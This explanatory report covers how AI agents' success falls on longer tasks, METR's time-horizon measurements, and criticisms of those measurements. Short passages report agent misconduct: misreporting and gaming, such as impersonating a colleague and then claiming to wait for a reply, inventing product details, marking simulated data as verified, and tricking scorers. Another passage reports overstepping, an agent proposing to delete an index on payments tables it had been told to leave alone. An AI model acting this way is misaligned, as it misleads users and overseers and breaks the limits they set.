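Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the highest partial scores so far, on a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, again using only the offline tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. The revision probably raised scores, since GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than on version 2.0. But on the same version 2.1 tasks, Fable 5.2 scored about ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra and six higher than Fable 5.1. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises as better at computer use.

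Almost all of these results come from companies testing their own agents or from groups that helped build the benchmark. Steel.dev notes that independent reproductions are still rare, and trials by ordinary users on tasks they chose themselves are even rarer. OpenAI published a table for Operator showing how often it completed the same everyday request in ten attempts, but the newer scores include nothing comparable.

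## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

Agents did far worse on OSWorld 2.0 than on the original test, whose tasks were much shorter. The usual explanation is that small errors compound, because even an agent that rarely makes a mistake has many chances to make one on a long task. A short formula based on this idea gives a useful first estimate of how far to trust an agent, but experiments show that it leaves out several important causes of failure.

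### The compounding-error formula

Let *e* be the agent's per-step error rate, the chance that one action goes wrong and nobody repairs it. Assume that one such error ruins the task, and that the steps are independent, so an error at one step is no more or less likely because of what happened at another. The agent then gets through one step with probability 1 − *e*, two steps with probability (1 − *e*)², and a task of *n* steps with probability

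(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to one half and solving for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*.

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task that it finishes half of the time. Repairing an error has the same effect as avoiding it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps ruin the task, and the length rises from 69 steps to about 693. Someone watching a few steps would hardly notice the difference between this agent and one that repairs nothing.

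The formula also shows how ambitious some launch promises were. Wu said that Devin could handle tasks requiring thousands of decisions. To finish a task of even 1,000 decisions half of the time, an agent can make at most one unrepaired error per 1,440 decisions or so, on average. To finish it 99% of the time, the agent can make at most one in about 100,000.

### Half-lives and dependable use

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to data from METR, a research organisation that rates each test task by how long a human expert needs for it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses minutes of human working time instead of steps, and proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If its half-life is one hour, it completes 50% of one-hour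 tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to finish two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon for a higher success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *p* / ln 0.5. The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last column gives Ord's estimate of the number of years between agents reaching a given task length at 50% success and at the higher rate.

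| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.2 hours | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.5 hours | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 9 minutes | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 52 seconds | about 6 years |

The delays are based on METR's early 2025 estimate that time horizons double every seven months, so faster progress would shorten the delays. Even so, an agent publicized for completing ten-hour tasks might be reliable enough to work unsupervised only on tasks of a few minutes.

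METR's measurements suggested that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was wider than a constant failure rate would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long rather than a third. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that supplied Ord's data, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord considered the Claude figure to be within the margin of error, but had not formally tested how well a constant rate fitted. It fitted people poorly: they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict about 6%.

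In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change with task length, and for every AI model the rate fell as tasks went on. On this curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

0.5 raised to the power (*t* / *T*)ᵏ,

where *T* is the 50% horizon. A value of 1 for *k* gives Ord's original half-life. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

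With *k* at 0.6, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord had first thought. At four times the 50% horizon, they succeed about 20% of the time instead of 6%. But they do worse on short tasks, and the 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, or half a minute for the agent in the table.

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord called horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Buyers who need 99% reliability should test the agent on their own tasks. They would need at least 299 tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

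### Do errors strike at random?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half of the time on tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were independent slips, it would have had mixed results on nearly every task.

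METR normally runs each task six times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would pass all six on only one task in 64, and fail all six just as rarely. Even on a 90-minute task, the easiest in this range, a constant failure rate would give GPT-5 less than a 7% chance of six successes. GPT-5's result therefore depended largely on which task it received. Longer tasks are more likely to contain something the agent cannot do at all, however many times it tries.

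Such differences between tasks could also explain why the failure rate seems to fall. The very long tasks that an agent finishes are mostly ones that suit it, and its failure rate on these is low throughout. The average rate would then fall with length even if the agent never became more careful during a task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

#### Chains of twenty jobs

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested in *APIFlow-Bench* whether agents pass or fail each job in a chain independently of the others. They gave 19 recent models single jobs in simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login to fetch a sensor reading, and chains of up to 20 jobs. The models passed 92.9% of the single jobs and 74.4% of the 20-job chains. If the jobs were independent, multiplying their separate pass rates would give 41.4% for the 20-job chains. The same calculation was almost exactly right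 for chains of two jobs.

Part of the difference comes from the grading. The grader checked only the last job and the earlier jobs it depended on, and successful runs of 20-job chains often made about 14 calls to the service, so the chains were shorter than they look. The result also excludes two simulated services in which no model ever completed the full chain. With those included, the pass rate was 60.9%.

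In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent did the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these runs came from two of the simulated services. Wan and colleagues concluded that a longer chain mainly raises the chance that the agent will meet a job it can't handle, which fits METR's observation about GPT-5.

#### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared success on separate tasks of different lengths. They tested ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. The table gives the average success rates and the results for four of the ten models.

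| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |

Khanal and colleagues concluded that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They treated a task of 30–120 minutes as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on the longer ones was 0.758⁴, or 33%, but its actual rate was 22.2%. However, Kimi K2.5 came very close to its predicted 78%, and Llama 3.3 70B did better than predicted, then recovered further on the longest tasks.

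The conclusion also depends on how one measures task length. In human working time, a two-hour task is 24 times as long as a five-minute one. If the failure rate per minute of human working time were constant, Kimi K2.5 would succeed on about 22% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeded on 79.8% of tasks at least that long. All ten models lost reliability far more slowly than Ord's original half-life would predict.

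The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25. This helps explain why, as tasks got longer, the average share of a task that models completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

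Some of the failures on long tasks came too early to result from accumulated errors. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to finish the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest, so the longest tasks were evidently harder from the start. The software also stopped any run that exceeded a fixed limit on steps or text, which may have cut off some long runs that would have succeeded.

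#### When the number of steps is exact

Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) avoided the problem of measuring length by using artificial tasks with a known number of steps. It tested nine older or smaller models on four kinds of task, and the compounding formula described the decline better than two alternative curves in 28 of the 36 combinations.

How quickly success rates fell depended heavily on the kind of task. Among three tasks in which the model received a series of instructions, success fell most slowly when the model had to track one changing value among distractions. Success fell faster when the model had to keep several account balances up to date, and fastest when the model had to edit a short text repeatedly, because one wrong edit spoiled all the later ones.

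The formula fitted worst on the fourth task, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none exceeded 33% with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so the formula implies a 76% success rate with 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Each of these figures appears to come from only 15 attempts, though luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

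Agents also made more errors as long runs went on, with accuracy per step averaging 58% in the first third and 44% in the last. This is compatible with the falling failure rate in METR's data because Mittal followed agents through individual runs, where one mistake made the next more likely, while Ord compared success across different tasks, some of which were easier for their length than others.

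Newer models also show sudden declines. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As parts were added to a task, success held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. An agent's results on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on slightly longer ones.

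### Causes that the formula leaves out

#### Wrong plans at the start

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to examine the full records of 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several agents work together. In the typical run, the error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through, but its effect on the outcome became visible much later. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were invented facts or results.

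They also describe one run from another test, in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code and then start a server with it. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nearly everything that went wrong followed from the first few decisions, so a count of unlucky steps does not describe this failure well.

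#### Lost history

AutoGPT forgot its earlier steps because they no longer fitted in GPT-4's context window. A larger window helps only if the model uses what is in it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports a study in which web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task. Their success rate could fall below 10% when the same task came within a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the window. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

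Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent never to touch a company's payments data. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on the payments tables, even though the instruction is still in its context.

Scaffolds often shorten the history to save money or space, which can make agents fail more often. If a summary leaves out the rule about payments, even a very attentive model cannot follow it. In Mittal's experiment, success fell faster with length when the model received a shortened history. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also warns that summarising or discarding earlier steps may reduce correctness.

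#### Impossible or unclear requests

Devin spent more than a day attempting a deployment that Railway did not allow. Newer agents can make similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that needs a product detail missing from the shop's website and makes one up instead of asking.

The agents that Wan and colleagues tested had tools for asking a question or reporting that they were stuck, but used them in only 8 of 1,710 attempts at chains that no model ever completed. They nearly always submitted a wrong answer instead. These chains did have solutions, so giving up was not the ideal response either. A longer task has more places where a request may be impossible or ambiguous, and an agent that doesn't stop at one of them can waste hours.

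#### Poor checking

In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents noticed that they were stuck in a loop, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, and soon entered another.

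These percentages show that the information needed to prevent a failure was often already available. They don't measure how often agents catch their errors, because the sample contains only failed runs.

### What better models, scaffolds and human checkpoints can fix

No study has compared these three remedies on all of the causes, so the ratings below are estimates from the available evidence.

| Cause of failure | Better model | Better scaffold | Human checkpoint |
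|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | Large help | Large help where tests exist | Some help, but needs many checks |
| Lost history | Some help | Large help if it preserves key conditions | Some help |
| Wrong early plan | Some help | Some help | Large help if early |
| Impossible or unclear request | Some help | Little help | Large help |
| Poor checking | Some help | Large help | Large help, at a cost in time |

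Better models make fewer slips. When Wan and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini passed every time was 26 percentage points below its average success rate. For the leading models, the gap was only two to four points. In METR's data, newer models had a lower failure rate at every task length, although Ord found little change in *k*, the number that describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on.

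Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix bad planning and forgetting. Their evidence is limited because they did not compare successive generations of models. On OSWorld 2.0, the highest task completion rate roughly doubled within months of the benchmark's release. Agents rarely failed there because of clicking or typing, so newer models have probably become better at planning, remembering and checking.

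Better scaffolds help most when they bring in evidence that the agent did not produce. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips that must meet many conditions at once, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models raised that rate to about 10%, and that adding separate software to check the plans raised it to about 65%.

By contrast, Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notebook for recording important facts. On long tasks, it helped none of the ten models and hurt six, probably because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space. Scaffolds can also cause new failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that a content filter shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

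The same study estimated which safeguards could have caught the errors in its 95 runs. An independent judge could have caught 74%, a fixed written statement of the task 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the actual files or web pages 43%. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same bad plan. These estimates come from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards.

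**Human checkpoints** divide a long task into shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues call such division the most effective way to improve reliability, but division alone does not improve it. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes a 70-step task 49% of the time. If the task is split into ten parts of seven steps, the agent completes each part 93% of the time, but it still completes all ten only 49% of the time.

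Splitting a task into parts helps because a person can check each part and have the agent redo the ones that fail. If the person catches every error, the agent needs about 75 steps on average to finish the task, compared with about 141 if the person checks only at the end and the agent starts again after each failure. But ten five-minute checks take 50 minutes, which may be more time than the agent saves. Redoing a part also has to be harmless, as it is for a draft report but not for a payment.

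If a person has time for only one check before the final result, an early one is usually best. Reading the plan takes a few minutes and may reveal a misunderstanding or an impossible request before the agent has built anything on it. The final check is more reliable if the person looks at the actual files, bookings or accounts, because the agent's closing message may repeat the error that caused the failure.

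## How fast has the length of tasks agents can finish grown?

In March 2023, when Richards released AutoGPT, the best AI model could finish about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five minutes. By February 2026, the best model could finish about half of those that take twelve hours. These figures come from METR, which has tested models going back to 2019. We can use them to estimate how prematurely agent makers promised a full day's work, although the most recent figures are very uncertain.

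### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures agents by task length because its researchers thought that agents usually had the skills and knowledge for single steps but struggled to string many steps together, as they explained when they announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR works out a time horizon in four stages:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
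2. It puts the model in a scaffold and runs it on every task, normally six times. Its staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%, which are the two horizons it reports.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which is a logistic curve. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

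1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.6, it is only a tenth. The table shows the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *b* of 0.6, which roughly describes Claude Opus 4.6, the best model METR had measured by March 2026.

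| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Success falls gradually, so an agent does not suddenly become useless beyond its horizon or dependable just below it.

### A time horizon is not a running time

An agent's time horizon describes how hard its tasks are, measured in hours of human work, though many people take a 12-hour horizon to mean that the agent can work for 12 hours on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write it bit by bit. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. A company's report that its agent ran for 30 hours doesn't show that the agent has a 30-hour horizon, because a slow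 agent, or one stuck in a loop like AutoGPT, can run that long on an easy task.

The task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand short tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

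| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) | – |
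| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes (5.3 to 66 hours) | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR, and tdo (2025) reported them in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another post there, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, quotes METR's announcement for that model. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because it rests on few long tasks.

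METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow to about 7 times its length in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

Other estimates also show faster growth in recent years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that task length was most recently growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

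By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It released an updated chart on 20 November, along with an analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

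The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from coverage of this update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to The Information. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four months. The two figures rest on different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign that growth had slowed by autumn 2026.

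### How long did the launch promises have to wait?

An eight-hour working day is 480 minutes, or 96 times GPT-4's five minutes. Since 96 is about 2^6.6, the best models needed 6.6 doublings to get from one to the other:

- at seven months per doubling, 6.6 × 7 = 46 months, or until January 2027
- at 4.3 months per doubling, 6.6 × 4.3 = 28 months, or until July 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model in the table with a 50% horizon above eight hours. It came out 35 months after GPT-4, between the two predictions. Using a GPT-4 figure of four minutes would add only one or two months to each prediction.

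The wait was longer than 28 months mainly because GPT-4 was ahead of the later trend. At 4.3 months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 implies a horizon of about two and a half minutes in March 2023, half of GPT-4's. Later models took some time to improve much on GPT-4. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% horizon as stagnating after GPT-4, then rising rapidly once developers used much more reinforcement learning. This fits Lee's view that AutoGPT's loop needed models trained on multi-step work.

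The next table places four of the launches on the curve. The horizons for the last three are estimated from those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The higher estimate for each assumes steady doubling between those two models, and the lower one is calculated back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 4.3 months per doubling.

| Launch | Date | Best 50% horizon at the time | Months until Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
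| AutoGPT | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 35 |
| Devin | March 2024 | 10–18 minutes | 23 |
| Claude's computer use | October 2024 | 31–38 minutes | 16 |
| Operator | January 2025 | 50–53 minutes | 13 |

Devin's result is the easiest to interpret, because METR mostly tests software work. When Wu promised an engineer that could handle thousands of decisions, the best models failed about half of the tasks that take an expert 15 minutes. The horizon was still under an hour in January 2025, when Answer.AI published its test. An agent built on the best models of the time was more likely to fail than succeed at a job like the 90-minute feature that one Answer.AI tester ended up writing alone.

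The figures apply less well to the two computer-use agents, since few of METR's tasks involve clicking through websites. The table leaves out the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, which failed even at very short tasks.

Agents may have become able to do a day's work later than February 2026, because the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is below eight hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves much less doubt, and that model came 42 months after GPT-4, still sooner than the original trend predicted. But these figures are for tasks completed half of the time, and a customer would want a day's work done more reliably. At 80% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 could do only tasks of about 70 minutes.

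### Objections to the measurements

The chart has become very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People often share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers, but METR says the chart does not show this.

#### Tidy tasks and messy work

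METR tests agents on self-contained tasks with clear goals and results that a program can score. It accepts that most jobs involve other people, unclear goals, and results that a program cannot score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent may manage a day's work in one occupation and a few minutes' in another.

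The horizons of agents used inside AI companies may be far shorter than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares that trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. It puts the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

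This comparison has two weaknesses. First, METR did not measure the 26.7 hours; Naam's figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Second, as Naam discusses, some real requests are impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time, however short the tasks. The true gap in ability is therefore probably smaller than 133-fold. But even with a tenfold gap, an agent with a horizon of one working day on METR's tasks could be trusted with less than an hour of ordinary work.

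METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

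Reinforcement learning helps explain this difference. A developer can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check each answer within seconds, but nobody can check a choice of research direction so quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's record is therefore good evidence about the promise made for Devin, but much weaker evidence about the promise that AutoGPT could run a business.

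#### Testers who were new to the project

METR's human testers see a task for the first time when the clock starts. An employee who already knows the code would often be much faster, and might need only 30 minutes for a task that METR rates at two hours. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for this reason, and says a two-hour task is best understood as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon is therefore less than a day's work for an experienced employee.

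Another bias works in the opposite direction: METR averages only the times from successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Testers could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

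The same analysis found that the doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. At the recent pace, an error of 2.3 times would shift the date at which agents reached eight hours by about five months. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

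#### Few long tasks

METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March, METR wrote that none of its roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results. A few tasks can change a reading a great deal, and METR published several examples for Claude Opus 4.6:

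| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Replace every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Falls by about 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, but possibly by 0% or 60% |

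The public tasks had such a large effect mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate. But without those tasks, the model would not have reached eight hours.

The horizon in the second row falls despite better results on short tasks because METR's curve has a fixed shape. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve can fit them only by becoming shallower, which raises its predictions for very long tasks. With those failures removed, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

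Doublings are also not all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. On the estimates above, models took about a year and a half after GPT-4 to reach 30 minutes, but only about 16 months more to reach 12 hours. Growth in their underlying ability has therefore probably sped up even more than the doubling times suggest.

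#### Has the 80% horizon lagged behind?

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the length of tasks the models could finish half the time (the 50% horizon) grew about twelvefold, while the length they could finish 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) grew less than fivefold. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for the older model and ten times for the newer one. Ord's constant failure rate would give a ratio of about three.

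METR describes the trends at the 50% and 80% levels as very similar, which is hard to reconcile with that year's figures. Its later analysis partly explains the discrepancy. A few failures on easy tasks can make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon, so the gap looks wider than it is. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon fell from ten to between four and five, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

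But these failures are real, so users still have to check even five-minute jobs. The 80% horizon has also grown quickly, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, a doubling every four months. It started much lower, so it will reach a full working day later than the 50% horizon did.

### Is progress speeding up further?

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

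METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the public part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

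The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic's public models alone could support an account of steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos, but thinks the scores of its unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, rule that account out.

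METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so the redactions do not suggest that Anthropic changed the result. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had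 several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

The assessment does not directly measure task length either. If twice the progress on the index meant twice as many doublings, the 4.3-month doubling time would fall to about two months. The 3.6 months reported for public models in November is much longer, although a trend fitted over several years would be slow to show a recent change. Like METR's chart, the assessment relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, so faster progress on them does not necessarily mean equally fast progress on ordinary paid work.

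## How much complete paid work can agents now do?

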